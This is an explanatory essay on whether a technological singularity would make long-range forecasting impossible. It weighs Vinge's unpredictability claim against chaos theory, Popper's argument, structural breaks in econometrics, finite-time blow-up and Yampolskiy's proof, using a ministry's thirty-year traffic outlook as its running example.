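# Forecasting when a technological singularity may lie ahead: the limits of prediction and the case for shorter horizons

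## The claim that prediction stops at the singularity

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technical progress, and it complicates forecasts that span decades. Suppose a transport ministry is planning a bridge and asks a forecaster for a thirty-year outlook on traffic. A colleague objects that a singularity may come within those thirty years, and that nobody can know anything useful about the world after it. If the colleague is right, much of the outlook may be worthless and the ministry should be told, but if the objection is wrong, dropping the outlook would deprive the ministry of figures it needs.

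The colleague objects that prediction stops at the singularity. The idea of a singularity is about seventy years old, and two of the three people usually cited for it never made that claim.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In May 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. In it he recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the sentence as one of two early examples of the idea. Ulam's sentence is a second-hand report of one remark, and it concerns whether human affairs can go on as before, not what anyone could know beforehand.

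The other early example, from 1965, is by the statistician I. J. Good, who supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. An explosion would follow only if each improvement did not make the next one much harder to find. Good, too, said nothing about a limit to foresight, and he made a prediction about the period after the explosion when he said that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

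The claim that prediction stops at the singularity comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), who made it in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first gave as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

1. Technology produces an intelligence greater than human. Vinge saw several routes to it: a computer, a large network together with its users, a very close link between person and machine, or improved human biology. From the steady improvement of hardware he expected the event between 2005 and 2030.
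2. That intelligence drives progress, and progress speeds up. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would, Vinge thought, open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.
3. Faster progress includes the making of still more intelligent entities, at still shorter intervals. Developments that people had put a million years off, if they expected them at all, would probably arrive within a century.
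4. At that point "our old models must be discarded", and extrapolation ends in the unknowable. Vinge's witnesses were the writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once set their unimaginable futures millions of years away, and now felt "an opaque wall across the future" at close range.

The argument's earlier steps describe a faster and smarter world, and its last step concludes that this world is unknowable. Old models may fail there, since relations fitted to an economy run by people need not hold in one run by machines. But a forecaster whose model has failed normally looks for another, so "unknowable" follows only if no other model can be found. Vinge had stated that premise earlier, in the stories collected as *Across Realtime*. Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes a definition from them in which the characters describe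 the singularity as a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must take over, and say that the new models are "beyond our intelligence". The unpredictability claim depends entirely on that last point. The 1993 essay supports it with an analogy to the rise of humankind and the testimony of novelists, but a novelist's trouble in imagining a plot is weak evidence about what a forecaster can predict about traffic.

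Vinge did not keep to the claim himself. In the same essay he argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, and that competition would favour machines with fewer built-in rules. He also thought the best way to guess about the later world was to reflect on "strong superhumanity", meaning a mind better in kind than a human one, not merely faster. If some guesses are better than others, at least some prediction past the singularity is possible.

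Vinge also stated the claim at very different strengths. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said of the singularity that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, answering a group of critics, he reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form and still thought it very credible. His intuition favoured the strong form, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable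 than before".

If the period after the singularity is less knowable than the period before it, the ministry has a reason to widen the ranges in its outlook. It would have a reason to stop the outlook at the singularity if the later period were completely unknowable.

### Three claims under one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the critics Vinge answered in 1998, had noticed that the word "singularity" covered three separate claims. The first is that technical change becomes extremely fast, which Bostrom called verticality. The second is that someone creates a superintelligence. The third is unpredictability, in the strong sense that we can't know what the later world will be like, rather than that we don't know yet. Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Sandberg credits Bostrom with the division and finds the same main groupings in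 the later literature.

Very fast change does not by itself defeat prediction. A debt that doubles every month grows very quickly, but next year's balance is easy to calculate. Vinge based his own dates on progress in computer hardware that was both rapid and, in his words, "amazingly steady". More recently, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. It then sets out the challenges that would follow and what institutions could do beforehand, including creating a legal framework for property claims on resources in space. The paper's predictions may turn out wrong, but assuming very fast change did not make it impossible to form them.

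Faster change does shorten the range of useful forecasts, though. Suppose that forecasts about household gadgets are useful up to ten years ahead at today's pace. If everything that affects gadgets happened ten times as fast, the same skill would reach only one year ahead, a serious loss for a thirty-year outlook. The loss also differs from one quantity to another, since concrete need not harden faster, or children grow up faster, when invention speeds up.

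Superintelligence without unpredictability is just as easy to describe. Imagine a machine that outdoes every human at intellectual work but costs so much to run that its owner can afford to ask it only one question a month. Next year's traffic forecast would barely change. Even superintelligence combined with fast change does not have to bring unpredictability. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three elements: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. He then reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two but rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier rises in complexity. A cosmic scale hides the kind of upheaval that would empty a bridge, so his view offers the ministry little reassurance, but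 it shows that a person can consistently accept the first two elements without the third.

A discontinuity can also be predictable, although Eden uses "singularity" for both a turning point in history and a limit to what people can foresee. For example, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in September 1967, and drivers across the country knew the date in advance.

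Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, distinguishes three schools of thought about the singularity and observes that their core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 contradicts the strong claim that nobody can see past that arrival. The ministry's colleague therefore cannot use the curve for the years after the singularity and also call those years unknowable.

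By 1998 Sandberg had distinguished three pictures of the singularity. In the transcension, people turn into something entirely different or are replaced by it. At the inflexion point, progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The prediction horizon, or wall, is the date after which events become too strange to predict, and Vinge agreed that this was part of what he had wanted to convey. By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of the term in use.

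The inflexion point deserves more attention than it usually gets, because in that version prediction becomes easier after the singularity. Sandberg writes the growth of knowledge as

X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t)

where X is the amount known at time t, X′ is its rate of growth, r is a constant and K is the most that anyone could ever know. While X is small the growth is close to exponential. It is fastest when X reaches half of K, which is the inflexion point, and by the time X is nine-tenths of K it has dropped to 36 per cent of its peak. A forecaster who stood at the inflexion point and trusted the equation would know that X could at most double from there. The difficulty lies earlier, since data from the early, nearly exponential stretch say very little about K. Whether knowledge has such a ceiling at all is also open, and Sandberg puts it forward only as a possibility.

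According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, writers have used the word "singularity" inconsistently, and people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend) no longer use it much. Forecasters today may well meet the same objection worded in terms of "superintelligence" or "intelligence explosion", and they would need to separate the same three claims.

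### Singularity and horizon

Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, and the usual illustration is a black hole. Brand explains that when a giant star above a certain mass burns out, it collapses until its gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. The boundary of the region from which nothing returns is the event horizon, and the singularity lies at the centre. Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that scientific laws and our ability to predict what happens next both fail at that point.

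Writers on technology often confuse two meanings of "singularity". A contributor to the website Science 2.0 distinguishes an "infinite singularity", where something measurable such as computing speed becomes infinite, from a "horizon singularity", which is a threshold, and remarks that physicists once confused a black hole's singularity with its horizon in the same way. Eden explains the limit on foresight by comparing it to the horizon, since nobody can look into a black hole from outside.

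Einstein's theory of gravity fails at the centre of a black hole, and so does every calculation based on it. The theory still applies at the horizon, so a physicist can calculate the path of a probe that has crossed it, even though nobody outside can observe the probe any longer. Forecasters are normally in the same position, since they cannot observe the traffic of 2050 either. The horizon is therefore a poor argument for the claim that nobody can predict what follows a technological singularity. That claim would hold only if the singularity were like the centre, where no available theory works.

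Vinge seems to have meant a weaker claim. In 1998 he described the borrowed idea as a place where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary", and he said nothing had to become infinite. Sandberg complains that many readers took the word to mean a mathematical infinity and wrongly dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

A horizon also depends on who is looking. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to an email list, agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the event as a horizon. He preferred "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the far side. Vinge's concession about the horizon limits the claim to what people as they are now cannot know from their present position.

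### The forecaster's own terms

Disputes about the singularity tend to mix up several things that forecasters keep apart. The terms below have fairly settled uses.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement, with a probability or a range, of what will happen | "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain here tomorrow" |
| Projection | A calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, without a claim that they will | "At this speed we arrive at six", from a driver who expects a jam |
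| Conditional forecast | A forecast that applies only if a stated condition comes true | "If the match goes to extra time, the home side has a 60 per cent chance" |
| Baseline | A simple rule against which to compare forecasts | Guessing that tomorrow will be as warm as today |
| Resolution | The settling of a forecast question by an observed outcome | The final whistle, for a bet on the score |
| Prediction horizon | The time ahead beyond which forecasts of a given quantity do no better than a simple baseline | For day-to-day weather, roughly two weeks, after which the average for the season does as well |

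Good's 1965 paper contained a forecast in this sense. Vinge quotes him as thinking it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the century ended without one. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, has no date and no outcome that would settle it. A curve of computing power extended to 2099 is a projection, and it becomes a forecast only when someone attaches a probability to it.

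Sandberg uses "prediction horizon" to mean a date in history beyond which prediction fails for everything at once. Forecasters use the same term for how far ahead a particular quantity can be predicted. Astronomers can give the hour of an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can say whether cloud will hide the one next month. In the forecasters' sense, the strong form of the unpredictability claim is that after the singularity no forecast made today would beat a simple baseline for any quantity, and that the baselines, which are rules drawn from the past, would be useless as well. The mild form is that the horizon becomes shorter for many quantities, by amounts that nobody has yet stated.

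## Find out which kind of unpredictability is meant

The future can be hard to predict for different reasons, and the reason determines what a forecaster can do about it. Astronomers unsure of an asteroid's path can observe it again and correct the orbit, but a publisher who wants to know how a novel ends can only wait if its author hasn't thought of the ending yet. When the ministry's colleague says that nobody can predict traffic after a singularity, the ministry should ask what causes the difficulty, whether it begins on a particular date or builds up slowly, and whether better data or a better model would help.

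Someone who calls the future unpredictable could mean that small errors can grow, that new knowledge can change events, that the process behind the data can change, or that the solution to an equation can go to infinity.

### Small errors that grow

In many systems an error in the starting point grows by the same factor in every unit of time. If error(0) is the error today, the error after time t is

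error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the rate of growth. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest error that the user can tolerate. Setting error(t) equal to that tolerance and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / error(0))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and that the user can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the horizon is about 20 days. Instruments that are 1,000 times more accurate would add only about 20 days, because the error would need ten more doublings to become intolerable. Another thousandfold improvement would again add about 20 days.

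Under this formula, forecasting skill fades gradually and the horizon has no final limit. Each halving of the initial error adds one doubling time, here two days, however good the measurements already are, so a forecaster with an unlimited budget could in principle extend the horizon indefinitely. A smaller λ helps more than better instruments do, since a quantity whose errors double every four days has twice the horizon. The formula holds only while errors are small, because two forecasts of the same thing can't differ by more than the system itself varies.

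Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who made the butterfly effect famous, argued that the weather is harder to predict than the formula suggests. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids obey exact laws but look to any observer like systems that run on chance. Two states of such a fluid that differ only slightly will, within a fixed time, become as different as two states picked at random. Reducing the initial difference cannot lengthen that time.

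*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion* states the two conditions the argument needs: errors spread from small scales to larger ones, and they double faster at smaller scales. Invented numbers can show how these conditions lead to a fixed limit. Suppose an error the size of a storm system takes eight days to ruin the forecast for a continent, an error the size of a thunderstorm takes four days to grow to the size of a storm system, and an error the size of a single cloud takes two days to grow to the size of a thunderstorm. A forecaster who misplaces storm systems has eight days of useful forecasts. One who gets those right but misplaces thunderstorms has 12, and one who misplaces only clouds has 14. If every finer level adds half as much as the level above it, the total approaches 16 days but never reaches it. Each improvement adds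 less than the last, whereas under the simple formula each adds the same amount.

In *Predictability*, a talk to American scientists, Lorenz (1972) gave rough estimates of how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. Small errors in the coarse features of the weather doubled in about three days, so halving them would extend the range of good forecasts by about three days. Errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, doubled in hours or less, so halving them would add only hours. He was less sure that errors in fine detail lead to errors in coarse features than he was of his other claims. He said that a forecasting scheme that generally gave good day-to-day results two weeks or more ahead would prove him wrong.

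The limit isn't settled even in theory. Critics object mainly that Lorenz's model combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a particular distribution of energy across large and small scales. If energy instead falls off steeply enough towards the small scales, the successive steps stop getting shorter and the fixed limit disappears. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale features may often limit regional weather forecasts, in which case better observation of those features would still improve the forecasts.

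Machine-learning weather models allow a new kind of test. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a neural network that learned from past weather and predicts the atmosphere in six-hour steps. They ran it from the recorded weather at 732 times in 2020 and compared each forecast with what then happened. They then worked backwards through the network to find small changes in the starting state that would have improved the forecast. Repeating this many times cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the error in every case by at least 77 per cent. In 61 cases they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and those forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33. The changes to the starting state were on average no larger than the errors that normally remain in records of the atmosphere.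 On Lorenz's theory, no starting state should produce skilful forecasts so far ahead, and Vonich and Hakim conclude that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month.

However, Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state knowing the outcome, and they have no way of finding such states in real time. Their forecasts therefore don't meet the condition Lorenz set in 1972. Some of the corrections also made up for faults in GraphCast. When they fed the same starting states to a second network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather could use only part of the corrected information.

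Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give another reason for caution. Networks of this kind learn from data that leave out small, fast motions, so they don't amplify tiny errors as physics-based simulations do. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, small errors grew faster and the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that loss may come from the one-hour version's own faults, which have more chances to accumulate because it takes 24 steps to forecast each day. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified model of the atmosphere whose equations were known. Networks trained on every scale in full detail reproduced the rapid growth of errors, and they forecast the large scales about seven times worse than networks trained only on the large, slow motions.

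GraphCast's slow error growth may thus come from its training data and be weak evidence about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim can fairly answer that they scored their forecasts against real weather, but a fit made in hindsight doesn't show that anyone could have made those forecasts in advance. Their work seriously challenges the two-week limit but doesn't disprove it.

The same research includes a case in which people mistook a limit on one forecasting method for a limit on prediction, an error that anyone who declares something unpredictable could make. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks now do it well with about forty years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a past day closely resembling today, but neural networks learn differently.

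A prediction horizon set by error growth moves with the forecaster. If it is 20 days today, it will still be 20 days next year. A limit fixed at 2045 would instead get closer, from 19 years away in 2026 to one year away in 2044. Error growth alone therefore can't create a fixed limit at the singularity. It could shorten horizons afterwards, if faster change made errors in forecasts of trade or politics grow more quickly. To show that, someone would have to estimate λ for a particular quantity before the event and explain why it should rise. It also isn't obvious that errors in social forecasts follow the formula at all.

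### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper put forward an argument about prediction that has nothing to do with errors of measurement. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist can work out its future course. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
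2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that no science of history could do for the future what theoretical physics does for the planets.

A commentary in Mises Wire calls the second premise the key step. Popper argued for it by saying that nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. Anyone who wrote down the theory of relativity in 1890, as a prediction of what physicists would believe in 1920, would already have discovered it. He thought this held for any predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, because a predictor that tried to work out its own future results would get them too late for them to count as a prediction.

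This argument is convincing about the content of discoveries but much less so about their number or pace. A patent office deciding how many examiners to hire for next year can make a decent forecast of the number of applications without knowing what any of them will contain. Demand for a new drug can also be predicted from the number of patients before anyone knows the drug's chemistry.

Popper wrote that his argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. It still allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a price ceiling will do to supply. It also does not apply to what past events have already settled. New medicine could change how many people born in a country in 2016 are alive in 2056, but it could not raise that number above the number of births. Apart from migration, those births therefore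 give a ministry a firm upper limit on how many forty-year-old drivers to expect in 2056.

Foresight declines gradually, because new knowledge accumulates and affects some quantities sooner than others. More data won't reveal what will be discovered, but they may well improve a forecast of how fast discoveries arrive.

This cause is the closest of the four to Vinge's story, in which invention drives everything else. It doesn't imply a date, though, because the argument was as good in 1757 as in 1957 and doesn't require a superhuman machine. A singularity could increase the amount of unforeseen knowledge. If a century of discoveries arrived in a decade, as Forethought suggests they might, a thirty-year traffic outlook would depend on far more unknown inventions than it does now. That supports the mild form of the unpredictability claim for quantities that depend heavily on new inventions.

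### When the process itself changes

Forecasters usually learn how a quantity has behaved in the past and assume it will keep behaving that way. A structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, after which the relationships fitted to past data no longer hold. The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon have worked out how such breaks affect forecasts. Their paper *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (2014) distinguishes three ways a quantity can be unpredictable.

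| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic unpredictability | Nothing known beforehand changes the probabilities of the outcomes | The next throw of a fair die |
| Instance unpredictability | Extreme outcomes have a real chance of occurring, at unknown times and of unknown size | The year and the height of the next great flood |
| Extrinsic unpredictability | The probabilities themselves change, in a way and at a time that nobody foresaw | Prices after an unexpected war |

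A quantity y is intrinsically unpredictable when D(yₜ | Iₜ₋₁) = D(yₜ), where D is the probability distribution of y at time t and Iₜ₋₁ is everything known one step earlier. It is extrinsically unpredictable when Dₜ₊₁ differs from Dₜ and nobody anticipated the change. No data or model can reduce intrinsic unpredictability, but casinos still make a steady profit from dice because they know the probabilities exactly. After an extrinsic change, the forecaster no longer knows the probabilities.

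A single extreme outcome and a lasting change look the same at first, but you can tell them apart after a few more observations. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an outcome at least ten standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average is at most 1 in 100, so the probability of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000 if they are independent. If extreme results continue and cluster around a new value, the average has probably changed.

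Making good use of old data does not protect a forecast from an unexpected shift. Suppose a quantity has averaged 100 for decades and its average jumps without warning to 130. The best forecast from the old data is still 100, which will be 30 too low on average until the forecaster notices the change. Hendry and Mizon prove more generally that when the distribution shifts, even a forecast that correctly uses everything known beforehand can be wrong in the same direction every time.

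The forecaster can recover after the break. Hendry and Mizon show this with Japanese exports, which fell steeply and unexpectedly in the 2008 financial crisis. A model fitted to the earlier years forecast too high while exports fell and too low while they rose again. A crude rule that added nearly all of the latest change to the latest figure couldn't predict the fall, but it adjusted quickly once the fall appeared in the data. The rule overshot at the turning points, but its typical error was still smaller, at 0.098 against the model's 0.124 on the scale they used.

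A structural break can thus make forecasts sharply worse at a definite date, after which they recover as new data come in. Better data may sometimes give warning of a break, and Hendry and Mizon mention surveys, leading indicators, internet searches and prediction markets as possible sources. They say that foreseeing some shifts can't be logically impossible, though they expect it to be difficult. They also doubt that anyone could write down a single distribution covering every future break, because too many possibilities are unknown.

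Some quantities can stay steady even through very large breaks. Over the centuries the average age at death has risen from about 40 to about 80, so a medieval forecaster who relied on the old average would have been badly wrong about the twentieth century. But Hendry and Mizon also report that in rich countries the average has risen by about two days a week since around 1860, except during the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed. A forecaster who relied on the yearly change would have done well for a century and a half.

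Of the four causes, a structural break best describes a singularity, which could quickly overturn relations fitted to an economy run by people. The strong form of the unpredictability claim matches what Hendry and Mizon call a doubly unpredictable process, in which nothing known beforehand helps and the old probabilities no longer apply. The colleague who takes the strong form would have to show that traffic and every other quantity would become doubly unpredictable, because a break doesn't necessarily make them so. The colleague would also have to explain why forecasters couldn't learn the new pattern afterwards, as they did with Japanese exports.

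A singularity also differs from the breaks that ruin economic forecasts, which nobody had included in those forecasts. People have been discussing a singularity for decades, so a forecaster can give it a probability. Suppose the ministry puts the chance of one within thirty years at 10 per cent, and thinks that without one traffic has a 70 per cent chance of growing. Even if nothing can be known about traffic after a singularity, the overall chance of growth lies between 63 per cent, if a singularity always prevented growth, and 73 per cent, if it always caused it. With a 60 per cent chance of a singularity, the range would run from 28 to 88 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use. Even if the colleague is right about what follows a singularity, how much the objection weakens the forecast depends heavily on how likely a singularity is.

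### Equations that reach infinity

Some growth equations reach infinity at a specific date, which is called finite-time blow-up. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, illustrates this with 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, and contrasts it with 2ᵗ, which grows exponentially but stays finite at every date.

The difference comes from the strength of the feedback. If a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, as in x′ = x, it grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If the rate is proportional to the square of its size, as in x′ = x², a quantity that starts at 1 follows 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, for the same reason that infinitely many steps fitted into 16 days in the weather example.

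No real quantity becomes infinite, so a blow-up shows that the equation leaves something out. For example, a coin spun on a table rattles faster and faster as it settles, and a simple set of equations for its motion makes the rate of rattling infinite at a definite moment. Anyone can predict that the coin will actually stop and lie flat, although these equations don't help to predict it. A published equation for world population also reaches infinity, on 13 November 2026.

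The forecast stops exactly at the date when the curve reaches infinity, but this limit is a property of the model. More data may shift the date, and a better model that includes the factor the first one left out, such as friction or scarcity, removes the infinity. The missing factor usually makes the curve wrong long before that date, so a forecaster shouldn't trust the curve right up to it.

Walsh also points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how one measures it. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a curve that looks almost vertical on one graph may look steady on another. He adds that machines could improve endlessly without getting far. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total never more than doubles.

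Like Vinge, most supporters of the singularity don't expect a literal infinity, and many claim only exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at a finite date. If someone does predict a date from a curve that reaches infinity, the equation gives no values beyond that date, but this doesn't show that people can't know anything about what comes after it.

### Whether an unpredictable future would be new

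Some critics accept that the future is unpredictable but deny that a singularity would change much. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, pointed out that if a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market and most of the weather are already permanent, rolling singularities. He asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

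Szabo's objection works against the bare definition, because if the inability to predict were enough, singularities would be everywhere and the word would explain nothing. But the stock market is only partly unpredictable. Investors can't say whether shares will rise tomorrow, yet they have a fair idea of how much shares move on a normal day, how often crashes have occurred and what shares have returned over decades. Pension funds use such figures to plan. If the world after a singularity were only as unpredictable as the stock market, the ministry could still produce an outlook, with wide ranges.

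In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler, who writes about machine intelligence, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He attributes the limits of prediction to chaos, the growth of small uncertainties into large ones. Chaos makes some things unpredictable within seconds and leaves others predictable for billions of years, so he sees no particular date at which prediction breaks down.

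Weather forecasting supports his point. In his 1972 talk, Lorenz suggested that weekly average temperatures and rainfall might be predictable further ahead than the day-to-day pattern. Lorenz (1975) treated climate forecasting, which predicts how long-term weather statistics will change, as a separate problem. People in Oslo can't forecast the temperature on a given afternoon six months away, but they know that January will be colder than July.

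Tyler is right that a claim of unpredictability means little until someone says which quantity it concerns, but he goes too far in blaming chaos for all unpredictability. A structural break can happen on a particular date and affect many quantities at once. A major war, for example, changes prices, births, trade and travel within months. A world war and an epidemic caused the two interruptions in the steady rise of the average age at death.

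The best reply to both critics, which starts from that fact, is that a singularity would make many quantities unpredictable at once, unlike the stock market or the weather. When forecasters can't predict one quantity, they rely on others that they can. If fuel prices become erratic, the ministry can still estimate traffic from population, incomes and the road network, and if its traffic model fails, it can use past growth. But if population, incomes, the purpose of travel and the value of past experience all became doubtful in the same few years, it would have nothing left to base a forecast on.

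The reply is good, but it is itself a prediction and needs support. Its defenders have to say which forecasts would fail together and what would connect them. They also have to allow for what Hendry and Mizon call co-breaking, in which shifts in several series cancel out. Money values have risen about a thousandfold since 1850, so a forecast of wages or bread prices made then would now look absurd. But because wages and prices rose together, a forecast of how much bread an hour's wage would buy would have been wrong by far less. A large enough upheaval might break such links too, but the reply's defenders would have to show this for each link.

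### Questions for sorting a claim

A forecaster who meets the unpredictability claim can ask the person making it the following questions.

1. Which quantity is unpredictable? If the answer is "everything", ask about a few quantities separately, such as the number of births, the price of steel and the date of the next eclipse. The answers will probably differ.
2. Does the limit stay the same distance ahead as time passes, or does it stand at a fixed date or event? A limit that moves along with the forecaster suggests growing errors.
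3. Would measuring the present more accurately help? If each halving of the error adds the same amount of time, the simple formula applies. If each adds less than the one before, there may be a fixed limit of the kind Lorenz described.
4. Does the forecast depend on what somebody will discover, or only on how much people discover and how fast? Popper's argument covers the content of discoveries and is weak against forecasts of their number or pace.
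5. Is the worry that old relations will stop holding? That is a claim about a structural break. Ask how likely the break is, which relations it would affect, and how soon afterwards new data would show the new pattern.
6. Does the date come from a curve that runs to infinity? If so, the model has failed, and the next step is to find out what it leaves out.
7. If none of these fits, does the claim rest on the idea that people can't foresee the actions of a mind cleverer than their own? That needs an argument about minds, and evidence about weather or exports won't decide it.

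## Check whether smarter minds are beyond all prediction

Only one argument for unpredictability belongs to the singularity in particular, and it concerns people's ability to foresee what a cleverer mind will do:

1. To predict exactly what an agent will do, a person has to be at least as smart as the agent.
2. After the singularity, agents smarter than any person will decide what happens.
3. So no person can predict what will happen after the singularity.

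The conclusion is much broader than the premises. The first premise includes the word "exactly", but the conclusion leaves it out. A forecaster who can't list the cars that will cross a bridge next Tuesday may still be able to estimate their number well. The second premise is itself a prediction about the world after the singularity, so anyone who relies on it already claims to know something important about that world.

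Vinge usually defended the first premise by comparing people with animals. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon. In his 1993 essay, he used a dog instead, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought it would not. If later machines were as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs or goldfish, people would lack the concepts they needed for prediction, and would not gain them with more time.

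### What Yampolskiy proved

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the first premise into a short proof. He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently" foresee its specific actions, even when they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

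Suppose a machine and a person face the same 1,000 decisions, and the machine does better on 10 of them. The person must have failed to predict the machine's choice in at least those 10 cases, because predicting it in time to copy it would have let them do just as well. The argument doesn't limit how many of the other 990 choices the person could predict. If the machine did better on 900 decisions, the person must have failed to predict at least 900 choices, but the proof doesn't estimate how often a superintelligence would outdo people.

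In some problems, greater intelligence brings no advantage. Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that noughts and crosses has strategies that no player can improve on. If two superintelligences played it to win, a child who knew the game well could correctly predict a draw.

Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than chance, and that people can usually foresee an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. His main concern is safety. An engineer who has to guarantee that a machine never does anything dangerous needs to foresee every action, and even one failure in 1,000 may be too many. The transport ministry needs only a reasonable range for traffic, so the proof matters much less for its forecast.

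Yampolskiy also draws on two ideas from computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Stephen Wolfram argued that nobody can predict what some complex programs will do without running them. Both ideas apply to simple programs as well as intelligent ones, so they give no special reason to give up on predicting superintelligence. They also leave room for rough predictions. Yampolskiy cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who built simplified versions of the kind of processes Wolfram studied and reproduced their large-scale behaviour without the small details.

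### The winner without the moves

Yudkowsky answers the first premise with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent player when one can't foresee his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky could guess either man's next move only by looking for the best move himself, so he would make the same guess for both, but he would still expect Kasparov to win.

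A rough calculation shows how different the two predictions are. Yampolskiy proposes measuring surprise by how much an event changes the observer's beliefs. When the observer ends up certain of what happened, a standard measure of that change is

surprise = log₂(1/p)

in bits, where p is the probability that the observer gave the event beforehand. If 30 moves look equally likely, whichever one Kasparov plays brings about 4.9 bits of surprise. If the observer gave him a 99 per cent chance of beating a club player, his victory brings about 0.015 bits. Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. For the result of a game the rule is backwards, at least for someone who plays against the machine, because a wider gap makes defeat more certain.

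A comment in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that the same is true of a coin. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of many tosses will come up heads, and no one calls the coin intelligent. The commenter is right that people can often predict a whole without its parts, but the two predictions rest on different knowledge. Tossing the coin again would hardly change the share of heads, whereas Kasparov would lose if each of his moves were replaced with a random legal one. People expect him to win because he chooses moves that lead to winning, and they can expect this even in a position no one has seen before. This kind of prediction is useful after a singularity, when past frequencies may no longer apply.

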